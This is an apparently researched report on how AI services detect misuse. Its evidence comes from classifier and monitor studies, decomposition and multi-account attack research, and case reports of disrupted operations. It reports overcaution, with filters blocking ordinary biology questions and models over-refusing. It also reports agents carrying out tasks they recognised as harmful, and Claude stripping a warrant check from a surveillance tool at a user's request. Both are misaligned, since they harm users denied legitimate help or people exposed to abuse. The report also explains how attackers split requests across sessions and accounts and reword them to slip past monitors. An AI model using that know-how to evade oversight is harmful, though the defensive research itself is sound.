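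A later version was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic says that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get weapons information. In a million conversations, the guarded model would stop about 96 of the 100 attempts, and the classifiers would add about 3,800 refusals of legitimate requests. Attackers would account for only about one in 40 of the combined refusals. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry, so the errors would not be spread evenly across subjects.

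*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the question. The older classifiers judged the two separately and could miss a disguise that was obvious when they were read together. Reading both takes more computation, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes as it writes, scores every exchange while adding almost no computation. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a stronger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier make fairly different errors, so together they do better than either alone.

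The researchers compared four designs. Here a serious failure is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
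| Two such classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newer designs clearly use less compute, but how the three rank on safety is uncertain because serious failures were so rare. The last row's result is based on one in about 198,000 attempts, and the second row's on two in 226,000. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design's rate was only 0.073% in this comparison, so the new architecture seems to account for little of that drop. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

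The paper also measured how much disguising a question reduces the accuracy of the answer. A Claude model answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when they were asked plainly, but 49% and 32% under two kinds of disguise. Wu and colleagues' model of disguised prompts assumes that attackers get full value from any answer that gets through, so it overstates their gain in at least some cases. The wide gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

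These classifiers detect restricted content and don't estimate what the user wants it for. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist who asked the same forbidden question would get the same refusal. Refusing both is easier to justify for weapons than for subjects where most people who ask have a good reason.

### Refusing alarming words

Researchers often measure a model's refusals with public lists of harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that these lists are a poor test because the requests state their harmful purpose openly. Few real criminals would ask how to do something "without getting caught". The lists are also repetitive. In one of them, AdvBench, more than 45% of the 520 requests are near-copies of others.

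Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests to remove the alarming language while keeping the harmful purpose and the relevant details. They then gave both versions to ten models and counted how often the models complied:

| List of requests | Original wording | Alarming language removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

GPT-4o complied with none of the original AdvBench requests but with 81% of the rewritten ones. The third list is a useful check because the researchers developed their approach on the other two.

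The rewriting changed more than individual words, so vocabulary may not explain the whole increase. A language model also judged which answers were harmful, and most of the ten models date from 2024 or 2025. Even so, the increase is so large that a model's refusal rate on the original lists is a very poor guide to how it handles concealed intent. Alarming words are useful evidence against people who don't hide their intent, but people who do hide it can easily leave those words out. A model that relies on them will also refuse innocent people who use them, such as crime novelists.

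### When the purpose disappears into the task

Requests to AI agents, which act through tools such as a terminal or an email account, may give no sign of their purpose. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 2,200 requests for coding agents. Each request describes a series of technical operations that would together do harm, without mentioning the harm. To refuse, an agent has to work out the operations' combined effect.

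The researchers tested nine models as agents, and their safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. Checking each step as the agent worked caught significantly more harmful requests than relying on the agent to refuse at the start, but some still got through. Having the model first work through what it would do and what would probably follow achieved part of this improvement without running any code. This makes sense if the consequences provide evidence that the request lacks. However, many technical operations are dual use (they serve both legitimate and harmful ends), and working out what a program would do can't show whether the person asking has permission to run it.

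In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied how well a request hid its purpose and how many steps the task took. They tested agents on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 tools. Better concealment lowered refusal rates for nearly every model at nearly every level of task complexity.

Longer tasks had no such consistent effect. Some agents refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues think these agents were failing at tasks that were too hard for them, and that the failures showed up as refusals, rather than that the agents were showing better judgement. If they are right, some of this apparent safety will disappear as agents become more capable.

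Having to plan the work also seemed to weaken the agents' judgement. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27% of harmful tasks when it had to choose its own tools, but 70% when it was given the right tool for each step. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 78% to 91% under the same change.

A refusal was much stronger evidence of harm from some agents than from others. When the agents chose their own tools, GPT-5 refused 78% of harmful tasks and 8% of harmless ones, so it was about 9 times as likely to refuse a task if it was harmful. Qwen3-32B refused 16% of harmful tasks and 19% of harmless ones, so its refusals were no evidence of harm. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 74% of harmful tasks and no harmless ones, but there were only 60 harmless tasks, so the true rate at which it refuses them could still be several per cent.

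The agents often went ahead with tasks that they could recognise as harmful. When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks involved potential harm, the models put the probability above 99%. The researchers report this figure only for harmful tasks, so the models might have said much the same about innocent ones. But *THRD* (2026), which describes a monitor for conversations, cites separate evidence that models identify harmful content better when evaluating text than when generating it. That is a reason to give the judgement to a system that isn't also trying to complete the task. A monitor can also keep checking as the agent works, whereas Ma and colleagues found that agents mostly decide about safety at the start.

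### Adding up evidence over several messages

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A classifier that judges one message at a time is poorly suited to detecting it, because the harm is apparent only when the parts are read together.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email from its IT department, and set up a new email account. If everyone planning to steal passwords makes all three requests, and 20% of innocent users make each one, then each request has a likelihood ratio of 5. If innocent users make the requests independently, 0.8% of them make all three, and the combined ratio is 125. But if half of the innocent users who make the first request also make the other two, perhaps because they run security training, the combined ratio is only 10.

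*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a sequential monitor by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which a language model rereads all the user's messages and the tools' outputs each time a new one arrives. The model then estimates the probability that the whole series is malicious and flags the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. In one variant, it lists up to five possible goals, gives each a probability of harm and uses the highest. Because the model rereads everything each time, a conversation with twice as many messages can require about four times as much reading. *TRACE* (2026) describes a related defence that picks out cues in the dialogue and scores two hypotheses about the user.

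Chen and colleagues' monitor doesn't read the model's answers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that this is a serious gap, because the same questions may be safe or dangerous depending on whether the model replies in general terms or supplies the missing detail. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the new question and the answer the model is about to send, then allows or blocks that answer.

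TurnGate is designed to block at the first turn where the answer would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful goal. To train it, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, marked that turn in each, and added 8,000 innocent conversations with similar technical language. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at the marked turn and penalised it for blocking too early, missing the marked turn, or blocking an innocent user.

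In the test results, a missed conversation is one that the monitor blocked too late or not at all:

| Monitor | Innocent conversations passed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked on the marked turn | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

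Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, allowed nearly everything even though it received the whole conversation, so access to the history is not enough if a classifier hasn't learned to use it. TurnGate blocked 82% of harmful conversations in time and 17% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with 1.7 for the sequential monitor. These ratios would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, because Shen and colleagues chose innocent conversations that were hard to tell from harmful ones.

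Much of what TurnGate learned was specific to the subject it was trained on. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity. A simulated attacker who changed approach after each block succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and just under 68% after five. TurnGate still did better than the other defences tested, but if a block only ends the conversation, the attacker can start again.

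### Was the flag in time?

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built a benchmark to test whether and when monitors flag harm. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with tools. In one part, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, sometimes mixed with unrelated harmless ones. The other part covers prompt injection, where someone plants a harmful instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and versions in which the agent refuses. An AI model wrote all the agent's actions and simulated the tools' replies.

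The benchmark gives a monitor credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and ends when the agent carries out the final goal.

In one example, the agent drafts an email at message 14 that would trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It later collects passwords from the replies and logs in to the company's system, and at message 68 it emails financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 would turn out to be correct, but nothing harmful has happened by then, and a company testing its own staff might want the same draft. A flag at message 71 would come too late for anyone to get the data back.

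The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Some were content-framed, meaning they judged whether the requests and other material were malicious. Others were action-framed and judged what the agent was doing. The table shows results for four monitors running on the Gemma 4 model, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The area under the ROC curve is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing:

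| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: area under curve | Split tasks: flagged | Split tasks: first flag in window | Injection: area under curve | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action, from the current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – |
| Agent's action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
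| Agent's action, from quotes another model extracts | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

On prompt injection, the content-framed monitor did little better than guessing. It has no timing score because every threshold flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts. This result depends partly on how the benchmark defines harmless, because in its harmless injection transcripts the agent reads the same kind of planted instruction but refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will therefore flag successful and failed attacks alike. Many of the flags on failed attacks might be useful to an operator who wanted to know about every attempt, but they would be useless to one who wanted to stop agents that had been taken over.

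Action-framed monitors also handled refusals poorly. Pramod and colleagues took harmful split tasks and changed the ending so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. On most models, action-framed monitors still flagged 28–48% of these altered tasks.

The monitors were much worse at timing their flags on split tasks than on injection. Harm from injection is easier to locate because it usually spans only two messages, the agent's decision and the action itself. On split tasks, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts, but even the best put its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that many fell on preparatory steps and one came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

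An early flag can still be useful. The content-framed monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Stopping there would have prevented all the harm, but the benchmark gives no credit for it. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags up to four messages early, the share counted as in time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. The start of the window is also uncertain, because an AI model chose it and a second model picked the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

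The right moment to intervene also depends on what the AI system can do. Shen and colleagues' rule suits a chatbot, where the danger is that the user ends up with enough information to act. An agent can do harm before it reaches its final goal, so its monitor needs to be ready to intervene sooner. In the password example, a monitor that waited until the final goal was within reach would let the agent steal from several employees first.

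A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, or 100,000 in every million, would raise far too many false alarms for a system that blocks users or sends every flag to a person. At that threshold, it would be more useful as a first stage, like Anthropic's probe, that decides which conversations get a closer look. Even a perfect monitor that judges one conversation at a time would find little if a user spread the requests over several accounts, because no single conversation would contain the whole task.

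## Can a service connect harmless-looking requests across sessions and accounts?

A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed it in full. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025.

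In another case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", but together they served a plan to bring European-made goods to Russian customers through third countries. The user also had Claude write briefings to the bureau's director that openly described the plan as a way to get around European trade controls.

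In a third case, an Iranian used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Anthropic says little about how it first detected these people. It says internal investigations into suspected weapons development uncovered the Yemeni group. It doesn't say whether the Moscow briefings prompted an investigation or were discovered during one, and it doesn't explain how it found the Iranian.

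In several other cases in the report, the evidence of a connection came from outside the text of the requests. Shared infrastructure led Anthropic to connect two groups of accounts that monitored Chinese dissidents. Shared hosting tied about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one operator. A tip from outside investigators exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In a case about software for attack drones, Anthropic linked nine accounts to one Russian team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Reviewing each account separately would have given no reason to flag those eight.

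The report contains only operations that Anthropic detected, and the company chose the most notable of them. The cases show that people split up harmful work and that investigators can sometimes connect the parts, but they don't show how often investigators fail. Groups that left no shared server or revealing briefing are the least likely to appear in the report.

### Remembering what one user has done

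People who spread a task over many sessions keep their own records. One Chinese-speaking hacking group in the report, which targeted about 50 organisations, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so it could resume an attack at any point. A monitor that starts afresh with each session has no record of earlier ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into parts, and three safety classifiers judged about 97% of the parts benign.

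The simplest remedy is to keep a record for each user, but a monitor can't reread everything a user has asked. If it keeps only the latest requests, a user can displace the harmful ones by sending harmless ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a better way to choose which requests to keep. A classifier scores each request, the system keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones, and a language model reads them together and judges the user.

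The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Judging users from their saved requests raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model they had trained to recognise these attacks. Saved requests therefore seem to help most when the model can work out how they fit together. Mixing in many harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably.

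*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposed recording what the user has obtained instead of which requests looked suspicious. Experts first list the capabilities each kind of attack requires. For password theft, these might include a copy of a login page and code for sending email. After each session, a language model reads the AI system's answers and marks which of the listed capabilities they supplied. Magnet adds these to the user's running total and flags the user once the total covers a set share of the capabilities for any one attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

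Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. In the table, recall is the share of attacks that a detector flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Magnet's precision follows from its other two scores:

| What the detector judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
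| Capabilities accumulated over all sessions (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the second method is three points of recall, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. Its advantage is clearer when an attacker floods the record with repetitive messages. In the most extreme version of that test, recall fell from 73% to 66% for Magnet and from 59% to 43% for the second method.

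Precision would be far lower in ordinary use. Assuming half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet flagged nearly 4% of the innocent ones. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Ordinary users might trigger fewer flags, because some of the innocent scenarios were failed attacks.

Magnet also never deletes old entries, which is a problem for innocent people who use a service for years. Suppose an attack needs five capabilities, and an ordinary web developer has a 5% chance of picking up each one in any month, independently of the others. Almost no developers have all five after one month, but 2% do after a year and 42% do after three years. Deleting old entries would prevent this, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

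Isak and Dressman acknowledge other limits to the method. It can find only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and they tested it on just two kinds of harm. They also assumed that the attacker stays with one user ID and doesn't adapt to the detector.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

To catch someone who uses many accounts, a service has to compare requests from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this as requests arrive.

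A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the request to the most similar cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close. The system stores the most suspicious requests in each cluster. If a new request looks suspicious on its own, or if its cluster has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to allow the new one. The system compares each new request with a summary of each cluster, which takes far less time than comparing it with every earlier request. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

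The researchers tested the monitor against an attack in which a weaker model directed stronger agents that each saw only part of the task. The weaker model could solve none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but it solved 37–40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing a request in 1.47% of innocent conversations. At the same false positive rate, the standard monitor caught 55%. When catching 85% of attacks, the new monitor interrupted 4.3% of innocent conversations and the standard one interrupted 9.0%. So a service can also use linking to interrupt fewer innocent users instead of catching more attackers.

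These rates are still high for a large service, since 1.47% of a million innocent conversations is 14,700. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows very large, and a real service probably has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. The innocent traffic in the test was ordinary programming and web tasks, while the attackers were doing security exercises, so the monitor could do well partly by recognising the subject. Separating attackers from people who test their own company's security would be harder.

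Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that rewording related requests could scatter them over several clusters, so the researchers redesigned the system to search a group of related clusters. People who try to get past a model's safeguards tend to reuse variations of the same attempt from new accounts, and the exercise unexpectedly showed that the monitor could detect the similarity. The researchers still conclude that their monitor "does not solve" the problem, because a determined attacker can hide the evidence.

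### Ranking accounts when intent is unclear

A service that finds many suspicious accounts has to decide which ones to investigate first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe a risk score that Anthropic calculated for 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

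Classic risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero, on the reasoning that an attack lacking one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add their components instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication gives a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though a dangerous program now exists. It would also give zero for someone who openly sets out to write malware but has no known victim.

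Suppose the three components had equal weight and the inexperienced user scored 0 for threat, 90 for the model's contribution and 80 for impact. The combined score would be 57 out of 100, enough to bring the case to someone's attention.

Multiplying the probability that someone will cause harm by the size of the harm correctly gives the expected loss, but it is a mistake to enter zero when the intent is merely unknown. A 2% chance of malice and a possible loss of £10 million give an expected loss of £200,000, which also justifies a closer look. Adding is a cruder way to avoid that mistake, and a high total may come entirely from what the model produced, so it is weak evidence of what the user wanted. Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to investigate,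 but not for concluding that someone is malicious.

Counting suspicious acts also seems to be a poor way to rank people. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. That group stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of the attack with little human help. The type of request was more informative, since the 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Because Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, these results can't show how often innocent users would get high scores.

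### When nobody can see who shares the answers

All of these methods need some trace that connects the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without such a trace. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a program. They could belong to three strangers with innocent projects, or to one person who controls all three and combines the answers on a private computer. If the requests, accounts and timing are identical in both cases, any monitor must behave the same way in both. A better classifier doesn't help, and neither does reading the answers, because those are the same too.

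The service can still stop attacks by refusing everyone who asks for some necessary piece, including innocent people. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, proved how much this costs when the attacker gets one attempt and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from innocent ones:

lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B / D

Here B is the number of innocent requests the service is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. To keep D low, the service picks the piece of each task that the fewest innocent people want.

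The researchers then built 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. For these, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the innocent requests. A service that blocked at most 1% of the innocent requests could block about 114, so the attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time.

The service does much better if innocent people use accounts it recognises and attackers always use new ones. It could then stop every attacker's first attempt by refusing newcomers, while blocking only 0.8% of the matched innocent requests. But this advantage disappears if attackers can try again. Innocent people also retry when their requests are blocked, so refusing every retry uses up the limit on wrongful blocks. Under a 1% limit, attackers would succeed 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen.

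Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, one of which was no defence at all. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten met both limits and reliably stopped attacks. The table gives results for the first attempt on the main test tasks, together with an imaginary policy that knows who will combine the answers:

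| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical policy within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knows exactly what each request supplies, treats all accounts as one user | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knows exactly what each request supplies, treats each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| Knows who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The second and third policies both rely on a perfect understanding of every request, yet one blocks far too many innocent people and the other stops nothing. More capable models will recognise more accurately what a request provides, but that alone won't reveal where the answer goes.

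Attacks are also harder to stop when innocent people often request the same pieces. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of task, where such innocent requests were common, at least 99% of attacks got past every acceptable policy on the first attempt, and all of them did by the second. When there was only one innocent request for each attack request, the best policy limited attackers' success rate to 40% on the first attempt and 84% after five.

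This explains why the clustering monitor did well in its own test but an adapted version of it stopped nothing here. Its scores separated requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. But once the researchers removed a telltale phrase left over from building the data, the scores did no better than chance at distinguishing attackers from innocent people who wanted the same piece.

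The result depends on strong assumptions. The researchers decided at random which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so nothing in the text could identify the attacker. They also assumed that attackers can get new accounts that nobody can link to the old ones. Real attackers are often less careful, as the shared servers in Anthropic's cases show. But accounts are easy to get in bulk. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

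The 1% limit is also a choice. If one innocent request in 1,000 asks for a piece of a harmful task, a policy that blocks 22% of those requests would refuse only about 0.02% of all innocent requests. A service might accept that to prevent a catastrophe. But nearly all of the refusals would affect the same people, such as security researchers.

### What better linkage would cost in privacy

The missing evidence has to come from outside the requests. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses, which are harder to change than a user ID. Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest stricter identity or payment checks, and point to the rules that require banks to verify their customers. These checks would make each new account take more effort to create. But people without the right documents could lose access, and everyone else would have to let the service link their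 questions to their legal identity.

Some operations in Anthropic's report show how linked records can be abused. In one, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform was designed to recognise the same voice on different SIM cards and to flag people who use encryption or a VPN. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A record of everything a person has asked an AI system could be just as revealing if a government demanded it or a thief stole it.

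Linking requests can also connect the wrong people. A French-speaking hacker in the report worked for a month using only stolen access keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. A service that kept a history for each key would have recorded the hacker's requests under an innocent customer. IP addresses have the same weakness, because strangers share them through offices, universities and VPNs. Treating a shared address as a reason to look further is safer than treating it as proof that two accounts belong to one person.

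Linking sessions within one account is the easiest step to justify. It uses information the service already holds under one name, and it raised recall from 45% to at least 72% in Isak and Dressman's test. Comparing requests across accounts raised recall from 55% to 66% in the clustering test, and required the system to process everyone's requests. The tests are too different to compare directly, but they give little reason to start with the more intrusive method.

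A service can also limit what it keeps. Magnet needs only a list of capabilities for each user, not full transcripts. Without transcripts, though, a wrongly flagged user would find it harder to show that the list is mistaken. Some customers pay for services that retain no content. That protects confidential work, but a platform in one of the report's biology cases used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

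Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can let people prove a fact about themselves without giving their name. Limiting each person to one credential would make it much harder for an attacker to pose as many users. It wouldn't stop several people from pooling their answers, or one person from dividing the work between companies. The operators of a network of fake dating apps divided their work this way, using Claude to hold conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, and shared its findings with the other companies after uncovering the scheme. Detecting such a scheme earlier might require companies to routinely compare their users' activity, which would spread the same private records more widely.

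## Can the decision rest on the requested effect instead of the intent?

If an attacker's requests look exactly like innocent ones, a service can't tell them apart, but it can still base its decision on the likely effects of answering. It can estimate what the answer would enable, how bad the worst plausible use would be, how much the answer adds to what the person could get elsewhere, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

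One person has lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks an AI system how to open it. Another asks for help planning experiments that would make a virus spread more easily. The worst plausible use of the cabinet advice is a small theft, similar advice is easy to find online, and the victim could replace most of what was stolen. The virus work could contribute to a pandemic, expert help with it is much harder to find, and nobody could take back the virus or the knowledge once it had spread.

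The expected harm of answering is the share of requesters who are malicious, times the amount the answer raises their chance of success, times the loss if they succeed. The expected benefit is the share who are innocent times the value of the answer to them. With invented figures, the two requests compare like this:

| | Filing cabinet | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the misuse succeeds | £500 | £1 trillion |
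| Added chance of success | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value to an innocent person | £60 | £1,000 |
| Refuse if the malicious share exceeds | about 71% | 1 in a million |

The cabinet advice is worth giving even if most requesters are thieves, so a gatekeeper need not guess their intent. The virus help is worth giving only if fewer than one requester in a million is malicious, and no conversation could make a gatekeeper that sure. In both cases, the requested effect is almost enough to decide. The share of malicious requesters matters much more for requests between these extremes, such as help testing a computer system for weaknesses.

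The most disputed estimate is often how much an answer adds to what the requester could get elsewhere. In 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerability, according to the news site DIGIT. If so, an answer from one more model adds little. But every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and a model can save an attacker time even when the facts are public.

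### From judging the user to judging the answer

OpenAI adopted a version of this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests, to illustrate the problem. They gave it two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the first prompt. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a calculation template without numbers.

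The new training, called safe completion, starts with examples that teach the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a useful alternative can earn helpfulness points even if the model doesn't do what the user asked. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. A weakness of this formula is that training can favour a minor violation that makes an answer much more useful. For example, a more detailed answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness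 and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, more than the safe overview.

OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour now restricts answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, for instance, but may not give targeted, practical help. Intent still matters when the user reveals it. Someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal, even for general information that the model would give to others.

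Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The fairest comparison is between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, but slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit acts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

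Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Models compared | Safe answers: refusal training | Safe answers: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The clearest gain is in helpfulness. On malicious prompts, automated graders scored responses more than one point higher on a four-point scale, but part of that increase comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice gets a higher one, whether or not the person wanted advice.

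On 620 biology prompts, the two experimental models were equally safe, and the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A service that judges requests by their effects should consider how harmful a model's failures could be, as well as how often it fails.

These tests graded each answer separately on a sample of ordinary traffic, so they don't show what happens when someone collects several permitted overviews and then asks for the missing details one at a time. GPT-5 also failed to refuse 22% of harmful tasks in Ma and colleagues' agent tests, described earlier. Some later work has not moved as far from refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's refusal boundary and tries to make the response more explanatory and constructive.

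### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

This approach is hard to apply in biology because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

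Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, whatever the user's reason for asking. When a classifier detected one, a less capable model answered instead. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter, which cut the number of questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, so most of the original blocks had fallen on questions that Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer, such as what a lab result means. The company says it accepted those errors because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The narrowed filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

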